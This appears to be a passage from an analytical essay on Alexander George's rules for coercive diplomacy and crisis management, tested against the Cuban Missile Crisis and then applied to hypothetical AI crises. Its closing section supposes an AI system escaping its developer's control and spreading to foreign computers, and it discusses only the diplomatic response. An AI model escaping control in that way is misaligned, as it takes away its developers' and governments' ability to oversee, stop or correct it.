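- Vadim Orlov, who headed the radio intercept unit on board, told his story to the journalist Alexander Mozgovoi, who published it in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). In this version Savitsky ordered his men to ready the torpedo while B-59 was still under water, and shouted that they would die but sink the Americans. He then controlled his anger, consulted Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.
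- Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, placed the incident after B-59 had surfaced. Savitsky thought the Americans were attacking, and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.
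- Arkhipov, speaking in Moscow in 1997, described low-flying aircraft, gunfire and searchlights that left Savitsky unable to understand what was happening. He said the commander "could have" dived and treated the encounter as war. He did not mention his own part, and used the word "nuclear" only when he referred to a newspaper headline.

Of the three, only Arkhipov was on the conning tower. He disliked the publicity and had reason to play the incident down. The incident does not appear in the report that the submarine commanders drafted in December 1962. The National Security Archive treats the testimony of Orlov, Ketov and two other men from B-59 as confirmation that Savitsky called for the torpedo, but none of those four saw the exchange on the tower.

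Popular versions claim much more. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* quotes Thomas Blanton, the archive's director, as saying that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". The headline of Space Daily's *The Soviet naval officer who refused to fire his nuclear torpedo* (2026) says he is the reason most people alive today exist. But in Orlov's account Savitsky did much to stop himself, and in Ketov's a blocked stairway helped Arkhipov. Nobody can say how likely a launch was. Even in Arkhipov's guarded account, though, American forces were frightening a submarine captain without knowing that he had a nuclear weapon aboard.

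### The U-2

In 1971 George considered three explanations for why the U-2 was shot down earlier that day. Moscow might have been deliberately increasing the pressure to get the Jupiters removed. Officers in Cuba might have acted without permission. Or the crews might have had orders to fire as soon as their missiles were operational, which, according to one American account, they became at about that time. George gave the most attention to deliberate pressure. According to later Soviet accounts, however, two generals in Cuba, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, gave the order themselves when they could not reach Issa Pliev, the commander of Soviet forces on the island.

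The ExComm did not know that Khrushchev had not ordered the attack. Some members reasoned that the Soviets must have expected an American reprisal and had therefore "decided on a showdown". Others wondered whether Khrushchev was still in charge. Khrushchev could not be sure how Kennedy would respond. George and colleagues wrote in the second edition that the shootdown and the American military build-up evidently convinced Khrushchev that stronger American action might be imminent.

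Kennedy's restraint was important because it gained time, though perhaps only a day. He refused to order an air strike on an anti-aircraft site in Cuba, although contingency plans called for one and his advisers pressed him to do it. He meant the reconnaissance flights to continue, and he did not think he could refuse again if the Soviets shot down another plane.

The shootdown also complicates George's explanation of the outcome, because he described it as the "critical trigger" that pushed Kennedy from the try-and-see approach to the tacit ultimatum. He also thought that the growing sense that events were getting out of control had probably helped to end the crisis quickly. If he was right, Kennedy adopted the stronger strategy because of an event that neither leader had ordered and that could also have led to American bombing the next day. It is then hard to say that Kennedy earned his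 luck by issuing the ultimatum, since the ultimatum was itself partly a result of luck.

### Tactical nuclear weapons

The second edition states as fact that Khrushchev had delegated authority to his commanders in Cuba to use tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons against an American invasion. The claim goes back to a 1992 conference in Havana, where General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the Soviet deployment, presented a draft order giving this permission. The National Security Archive notes that Malinovsky, the defence minister, never signed the order. Gribkov and other Soviet participants said that Malinovsky had given the permission orally before the commanders left for Cuba.

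The written orders published since then suggest otherwise. On 22 October Moscow told Pliev to prepare to repel an attack with all his forces except the nuclear ones. On 27 October Malinovsky (1962) sent him a telegram that "categorically" confirmed a ban on using nuclear weapons from missiles, cruise missiles, short-range Luna rockets or aircraft without orders from Moscow. According to *Warsaw Pact*, an article on the crisis's lessons for Soviet nuclear operations, Pliev had no authority to use medium-range or tactical nuclear missiles at any time during the crisis.

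The word "confirm" suggests that the ban already existed, though Malinovsky might have been cancelling an earlier oral permission in writing. But if Moscow ever delegated the authority, it had withdrawn it by the most dangerous day of the crisis, so the second edition's statement is at best misleading. The second edition used the supposed delegation to explain why Khrushchev found the prospect of an American attack so alarming, but he had enough reason for alarm without it.

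Although the tactical units were under orders not to fire, they "certainly had the capability" to launch their own warheads, according to the National Security Archive. Malinovsky's *Telegram from TROSTNIK to PAVLOV* (1962), which uses code names for himself and Pliev, ordered six nuclear bombs, twelve Luna warheads and eighty cruise-missile warheads home on 20 November. Soviet officers had shot down the U-2 without waiting for Moscow's permission, and in an invasion, officers under heavy attack might have had these nuclear weapons and no contact with Moscow.

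This evidence weakens Acheson's position more than George's. An air strike would probably have killed Soviet soldiers on an island with 98 tactical warheads, and many of Kennedy's advisers expected bombing to lead to an invasion. Kennedy did not know how many warheads there were or who could fire them, but his decision to delay an attack now looks wiser than it did in 1971.

### Luck and caution

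Several scholars think histories of the crisis understate the role of luck. Plokhy, in *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think*, argues that Soviet sources and KGB archives show that "sheer luck", more than anything else, prevented nuclear war. Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, focuses more on how people learn from such escapes. Many accounts assume that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution, so every crisis that ends peacefully can be taken as proof that leaders can control the next one. Pelopidas examined how the French understood the Cuban crisis and found this overconfidence particularly acute.

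Scott Sagan, who wrote the chapter on Japan for George's second edition, found evidence of this danger on the American side when he studied accidents and false alarms in the US nuclear forces for *The Limits of Safety* (1993). On the night of 25 October, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and sounded the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault set off the wrong alarm, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors until an officer drove out to stop them. On 27 October, a U-2 on a mission from Alaska strayed over Soviet territory, and American fighters with nuclear missiles took off to escort it home. Sagan argued that complicated organisations produce such failures even when everyone is trying to prevent them, and that additional safeguards, such as the alarm at Volk Field, can create new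 ways to fail.

The best argument against attributing the outcome to luck is that Kennedy and Khrushchev kept small incidents from becoming large ones. Kennedy moved the interception line from 800 to 500 miles from Cuba to give the Soviets more time. He let the tanker *Bucharest* through without a search, and the navy had instructions to aim at rudders and propellers if it had to fire. Khrushchev did not use submarines to interfere with the blockade, and his defence minister repeated the ban on using nuclear weapons. Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* also criticizes writers for invoking luck to promote whatever policy they already prefer.

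*Use of Naval Force in Crises* (Bouchard, 1988) makes a distinction that helps to show the limits of this reply. Bouchard used "decoupling" for the moment when national leaders lose control of encounters between forces on the spot. He then asked separately what keeps an escalation there from spreading upwards to the leaders. The U-2 shootdown was a case of decoupling, and Kennedy kept it from spreading by refusing to retaliate. His caution could not have stopped Savitsky from firing. It might have limited what happened afterwards, but holding back after a nuclear attack on American warships would have been far harder than holding back after the loss of one plane.

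In *Facing Nuclear War*, Lebow (2023) uses counterfactuals to argue that the risk of runaway escalation was higher than most people assume. This is plausible, but any such estimate depends on guesses about how Kennedy would have responded to events that did not happen. Finding out what stopped each incident would provide better evidence. Deliberate safeguards, such as a rule requiring a second officer's consent, would support the caution view if they were usually the reason, while chance events, such as a blocked stairway, would support the luck view.

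The disagreement about B-59 matters because Ketov's version gives luck a larger role than Orlov's does. Russian documents on the submarine operation, which are still classified, might show what rules governed the torpedoes and whether the other three captains came close to using theirs. Malinovsky's telegram of 27 October does not settle the matter, because he sent it to Pliev and did not mention torpedoes. Comparing the Cuban case with other crises is less likely to help, because there have been few nuclear crises and none led to nuclear war.

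### What the result says about the strategy

How much of the outcome was luck remains unsettled, but the absence of war is only weak evidence that Kennedy's strategy was good. Suppose that a sound strategy would have avoided war 95 times in 100, and a reckless one 70 times in 100. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should, after learning that there was no war, be only about 58 per cent confident that the strategy was sound. A war would have been much stronger evidence, raising the probability that the strategy was reckless to about 86 per cent.

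George relied on the outcome more than he should have. He wrote in 1971 that, "judging by the results", Kennedy had handled the problems of coercive diplomacy skilfully, although he added that the results "could easily have been otherwise". In the second edition he and Simons warned against treating a failure as proof that an administration had been inept, and the same caution applies to success. Kennedy's refusal to retaliate for the downed U-2 was a good decision given what he knew, and would have been even if the crisis had ended badly. The pursuit of the submarines was more dangerous than Kennedy or George realised, and the fact that no one fired does not make it a model for later presidents.

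## George's rules for managing a crisis, and whether they fit an AI crisis

A government that threatens its opponent also has to keep the confrontation from becoming a war that neither side wants. George called this crisis management, and he published rules for it four years before the first edition of his book on coercive diplomacy. The two tasks conflict because coercion works best on an opponent who is frightened and short of time, while crisis management means giving him time and reassuring him that no large attack is coming.

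### How George derived the rules

The rules began as an explanation of why Kennedy preferred the blockade. In *Presidential Control of Force*, George (1967) distinguished "gross military capabilities" from "usable options". Kennedy had plenty of aircraft that could bomb Cuba, but he would use them only in a way that also served his diplomacy. George read the published accounts of the ExComm's meetings and identified seven criteria that its members had, in effect, used to compare an air strike with a blockade.

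| Criterion in 1967 | Air strike | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| The president controls each step | No rating | Met |
| It clearly shows resolve and a limited aim | Failed | Weak or uncertain |
| It works reliably, with small forces and little unintended damage | Failed | No rating |
| It does not push the opponent to escalate at once | Failed | Weak or uncertain |
| Diplomacy can accompany it | Failed | Met |
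| It leaves pauses | No rating | Met |
| It does not look like the start of a large war | Failed | Met |

The proposed air strike did badly because it would have had to be much bigger than the few sorties, lasting a few minutes, that its advocates had hoped for. Planners concluded that the aircraft would also have to hit airfields, air defences and warhead stores, and that even then some missiles might survive or be launched at the United States. Sorensen called the problem of advance warning "unsolvable". Robert Kennedy said that without a warning the attack would be "a Pearl Harbor in reverse". With a blockade, by contrast, the president could proceed in steps, approve each one himself, and slow down or speed up as Khrushchev responded.

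George's ratings also show what Kennedy gave up, since the blockade was doubtful as a demonstration of resolve.

George took his criteria from the Cuban crisis, so its peaceful end cannot confirm them. His main comparison was Korea in 1950. That October, President Harry Truman allowed General Douglas MacArthur to go on fighting any Chinese forces he met as long as he judged that he had a reasonable chance of success. By 9 November the National Security Council knew that Chinese troops had entered the war in strength, and it wanted to explore negotiations. The Chinese had broken off contact. Nobody had changed MacArthur's instructions, and he resumed his march towards the Chinese border. In late November a Chinese offensive sent his forces into the longest retreat in American military history. Truman's senior advisers had all worried about the advance, but none raised it with him.

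George and colleagues counted four violations in Washington's conduct: it allowed no pause, its military action contradicted its diplomacy, its signals about American aims were inconsistent, and it gave China an urgent reason to escalate. The case supports the rules, though George judged it with hindsight. It also exposes a weakness in the rule about pauses. George thought the Chinese might have broken contact deliberately to give the Americans time to reconsider. If so, they created the kind of pause he recommended, and MacArthur and Washington misread it as a sign that China was withdrawing or had only limited aims.

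### The nine rules and the missile crisis

In the 1971 book, George moved pauses to second place among his rules and added that the president must suppress statements that could confuse the opponent. He also conceded that precise, low-damage force is difficult to achieve and might not always be essential. George and colleagues dropped the chapter containing the rules from the second edition because they thought readers in the 1990s no longer needed it. By then George had put a fuller version into *Avoiding War* (1991), a volume he edited on crises that did and did not end in war. In *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy* (2008), Levy traces that later work back to the 1971 chapter.

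The 1991 version of George's rules has two political requirements (limited objectives and limited means) and seven operational ones. It replaces the criterion about military effectiveness with two rules about diplomacy, which call for signaling a readiness to negotiate and leaving the opponent a way out.

| Rule | Kennedy in October 1962 |
|---|---|
| Limit objectives | He demanded the removal of the missiles, and left Castro in power |
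| Limit means | He began with a blockade |
| Keep control at the top | He supervised the quarantine closely, but B-59 and the stray U-2 escaped his control |
| Create pauses | He gave Soviet ships time to turn back |
| Coordinate diplomatic and military moves | He exchanged letters with Khrushchev while the quarantine was in force |
| Keep demonstrations of resolve limited | The quarantine killed nobody |
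| Avoid moves that look like preparation for major war | He broke this rule: troops gathered in Florida and nuclear forces went on high alert |
| Signal readiness to negotiate | His letter of 27 October accepted an exchange |
| Leave a way out | He offered the non-invasion pledge and, privately, the removal of the Jupiters |

Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba drew its value from the threat of invasion, so breaking the rule against moves that suggest a major war gave him more to offer. It also raised the risk of a Soviet misjudgment.

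### When a pause weakens a threat

Good crisis management tends to weaken two of the conditions that George thought most favourable to coercion: a sense of urgency and the opponent's fear of escalation. A pause gives the opponent time to think, but he also learns from it that he can wait, and he may use the time to strengthen his position. George reported that Kennedy ruled out a purely diplomatic approach partly because it might have set off a rush to exploit the missiles before the United States acted.

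Fear of losing control normally gives a leader a reason to slow down, but on 27 October it pushed Kennedy to hurry. After the loss of the U-2, he could no longer assume that another few days of quarantine would be safer than demanding a quick answer. A deadline would put pressure on Khrushchev and might also shorten a confrontation that neither man fully controlled. A deadline can rarely do both, because waiting must be more dangerous than pressing for an answer, and the opponent must see that danger too. If only one side sees it, the other is likely to take a deadline as a sign that an attack is coming.

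Later writers on crisis management have been warier of deadlines. In *Understanding the Historical Record*, a study of crises between the United States and China, Michael Swaine sets out eight principles adapted from a list by the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston. One is to avoid ultimatums and let the adversary back down without humiliation. Swaine thinks ultimatums are especially risky when they are meant to compel an action, which was Kennedy's aim.

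But Swaine admits that his principles may weaken a leader who wants the other side to back down unilaterally, and he cites George's concern that purely low-risk strategies could preserve peace while sacrificing a state's core interests. A leader who wants both peace and the concession has to judge how much danger to accept, because no list of rules can settle that. In 1971, George also suggested that confidence in crisis management might have tempted the Kennedy and Johnson administrations into conflicts whose importance they had not soberly weighed.

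### From the Cold War to AI

George's ideas have reached at least one current manual that discusses artificial intelligence. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, current to August 2026, gives American officials thirteen guidelines, including versions of all eight of Swaine's principles. It draws on more than fifteen years of simulations and dialogues with Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers, in a project that Swaine helped lead. The manual does not name George or offer separate guidelines for AI. Applying his rules to the crises below is therefore an inference, and a fairly large one, because he wrote them for governments that commanded their own armed forces.

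Richard Goodwin, who had advised both Kennedy and Johnson, would probably have objected to applying George's rules to an AI crisis. He wrote in 1968 that generalising from one crisis to another "almost guarantees error", and that strategic theory could make leaders believe they controlled events when they did not. George and colleagues thought most of his concerns were relevant but overstated. They replied that leaders draw on the past anyway, often through crude rules such as "If appeasement, then World War III". They argued that a theory that names the important conditions can help leaders see how a new case differs from an old one.

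That is a good reason to use the rules as a checklist for an AI crisis, but it doesn't show that following them would work. Stein (2008) observes in *Crisis Management* that George worked in the "highly structured environment of the Cold War". In 1962 two governments owned the weapons in dispute, and each government's leader could order them moved. In a crisis over AI, private companies might own the systems, and the governments might disagree about what the systems could do.

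### A military crisis with less time

The closest match to George's subject is an ordinary military crisis, such as one over Taiwan, in which both sides use AI to collect intelligence and advise commanders. The Quincy Institute argues that AI can process more information, reduce human error and give earlier warning. It also warns that AI can leave leaders too little time to decide, give them false confidence in machine assessments, favour threats over de-escalation, and produce automated exchanges outside human control. These are the institute's judgments, and the manual reports no experiment comparing crises with and without AI, so it doesn't show whether the benefits or the dangers would be greater.

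In an AI crisis, George's rule about pauses would be the first to become harder to follow. According to the Quincy Institute, a difference in tempo already causes trouble between China and the United States. Chinese leaders tend not to answer foreign messages until they have agreed among themselves what caused a crisis, what line to take and what they want afterwards. American leaders tend to read the silence as hostile, as they did after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Faster analysis in Washington would not speed up agreement in Beijing, but it could make the same silence seem longer and so more suspicious.

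Presidential control would also become harder to judge. Truman kept formal authority over MacArthur in 1950, and MacArthur did not exceed his instructions, but those instructions left him to make the crucial estimate of the chance of success. A government that authorised an automated system to respond to an attack could repeat this mistake, because the system might follow its orders exactly and still be wrong about whether an attack had begun. Requiring a person's approval would help only if that person had the time and information to refuse. Pauses would have to be designed into the system before the crisis, since a president might not be able to add them once it had started.

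### An ultimatum to stop a training run

A crisis could also arise over an AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states could deter a rival's bid for dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage its projects. In George's terms, such a threat is deterrence if made before the rival starts a project and coercive diplomacy if made once the project is under way. Neither term would apply to actually wrecking the data centre, just as neither would have applied to bombing the missile sites in Cuba.

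Suppose one government tells another to halt the training of a powerful AI model within three days, and threatens to disable the data centre if it refuses. This demand looks easier to meet than Kennedy's, because the opponent would have to stop short of a goal rather than undo something finished, but compliance would be much harder to verify. American aircraft could photograph missile sites in Cuba, whereas a photograph of a data centre does not show which model its computers are training. Even if the data centre's electricity use fell, the work might have moved elsewhere. The developer could also save a copy of the partly trained model and resume training later.

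Poor verification gives the opponent a third choice, which is to claim he has complied and carry on in secret. The earlier comparison for George's logic can include this choice. Let q be the chance that the other side catches him if he cheats, and assume that if caught, he loses the inducement and faces the same expected punishment as if he had openly refused. With the other symbols as before, honest compliance beats cheating only when C < q × (I + p × P).

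The invented numbers used earlier for Khrushchev were a loss of 10, an inducement of 6 and an expected punishment of 7. With these numbers, complying still beats refusing openly, but it beats cheating only if q, the chance of detection, is greater than 10/13, or about 77 per cent. Missiles on open ground might be that easy to detect. A training run probably would not be, without inspectors or some technical means of checking what the computers were doing. A bigger threat could make up for a lower chance of detection, but would also make the crisis more dangerous.

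The deadline would also have a weaker basis. Kennedy's advisers had an estimate of when the missiles would be ready to fire. A training run may have a planned end, but the developer may not know when the model will become dangerous, and an outsider would know less. The model might be useful before the run ended or need months of further work afterwards. Announcing a deadline could also prompt the developer to hurry or move the project, much as Kennedy feared a diplomatic note would speed up the work in Cuba.

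According to the Quincy Institute, American leaders may dismiss early Chinese warnings and ultimatums with deadlines as bluff unless military moves accompany them. Chinese leaders have tended to treat even defensive American preparations as escalation. Each government might therefore have to choose between making a threat the other would ignore and moving forces in a way that looked like the start of a war.

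Carrying out the threat would raise most of the objections that defeated the air strike proposal in 1962. A warning would give the developer time to copy the model, and an attack without one would look like unprovoked aggression. Bombing could kill engineers and still miss copies held elsewhere. A cyberattack might avoid deaths, but it would be a poor signal if the victim could not tell who had launched it or how far they meant to go. The Quincy Institute warns that Beijing would be extremely sensitive to attacks on the command and intelligence systems behind its nuclear deterrent. If a cyberattack on a data centre spread to military networks, or seemed to, it could look like preparation for a much larger war.

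The most promising way out would be a matching halt. If the coercing government stopped a comparable project of its own, its opponent would lose much less by complying, because it would no longer fall behind. This would resemble the Jupiter trade, except that secrecy would be a serious handicap. Kennedy could hide his side of the bargain from the public because Khrushchev would eventually see whether the Jupiters had gone. Two governments that had stopped AI training would need to keep checking each other, and each might fear that inspectors would steal its methods.

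Even then, George's asymmetry of motivation might be missing. Kennedy could demand that Khrushchev remove the missiles without demanding that he give up Cuba. A government that regards leadership in AI as vital to its survival may not see any demand about AI as limited in this way, and if both governments think like this, neither has reason to expect the other to care less. An ultimatum would then resemble the 1941 oil embargo against Japan more than the message to Dobrynin.

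### A system outside its developer's control

George's rules fit least well if an AI system escapes its developer's control and starts running on computers in other countries. Coercive diplomacy works only if the opponent understands a demand and can decide to meet it. Threatening the developer's government would achieve little if that government could not stop the system either. Pauses, usually the safest of George's recommendations, could give the system time to spread.

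The rules would still apply between the governments, which might not agree that they were facing an accident. The Quincy Institute reports that in simulations Chinese leaders begin by asking who is to blame and whether the event could plausibly be an accident. American officials tend to push for an early conversation between the two presidents, which can force the Chinese president into a rigid public position before his government has reached a view. An American request for immediate access to affected computers in China might fail for a similar reason. In the simulations, Chinese participants would let foreigners search for missing airmen in waters China claims, but not recover the aircraft. Chinese leaders might likewise accept technical warnings but refuse foreign investigators.

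Limited objectives would help here. A government could first ask for the information needed to contain the system, and leave blame and compensation for later. It would also need someone to call. The United States and China have discussed joint crisis guidelines in official talks, but according to the Quincy Institute they had reached no final agreement by August 2026. They also had no private channel between trusted officials or former officials, of the kind that had helped during past tensions. Their existing arrangements are mostly between the two militaries, while the first people to notice an escaped AI system would probably work for a company.
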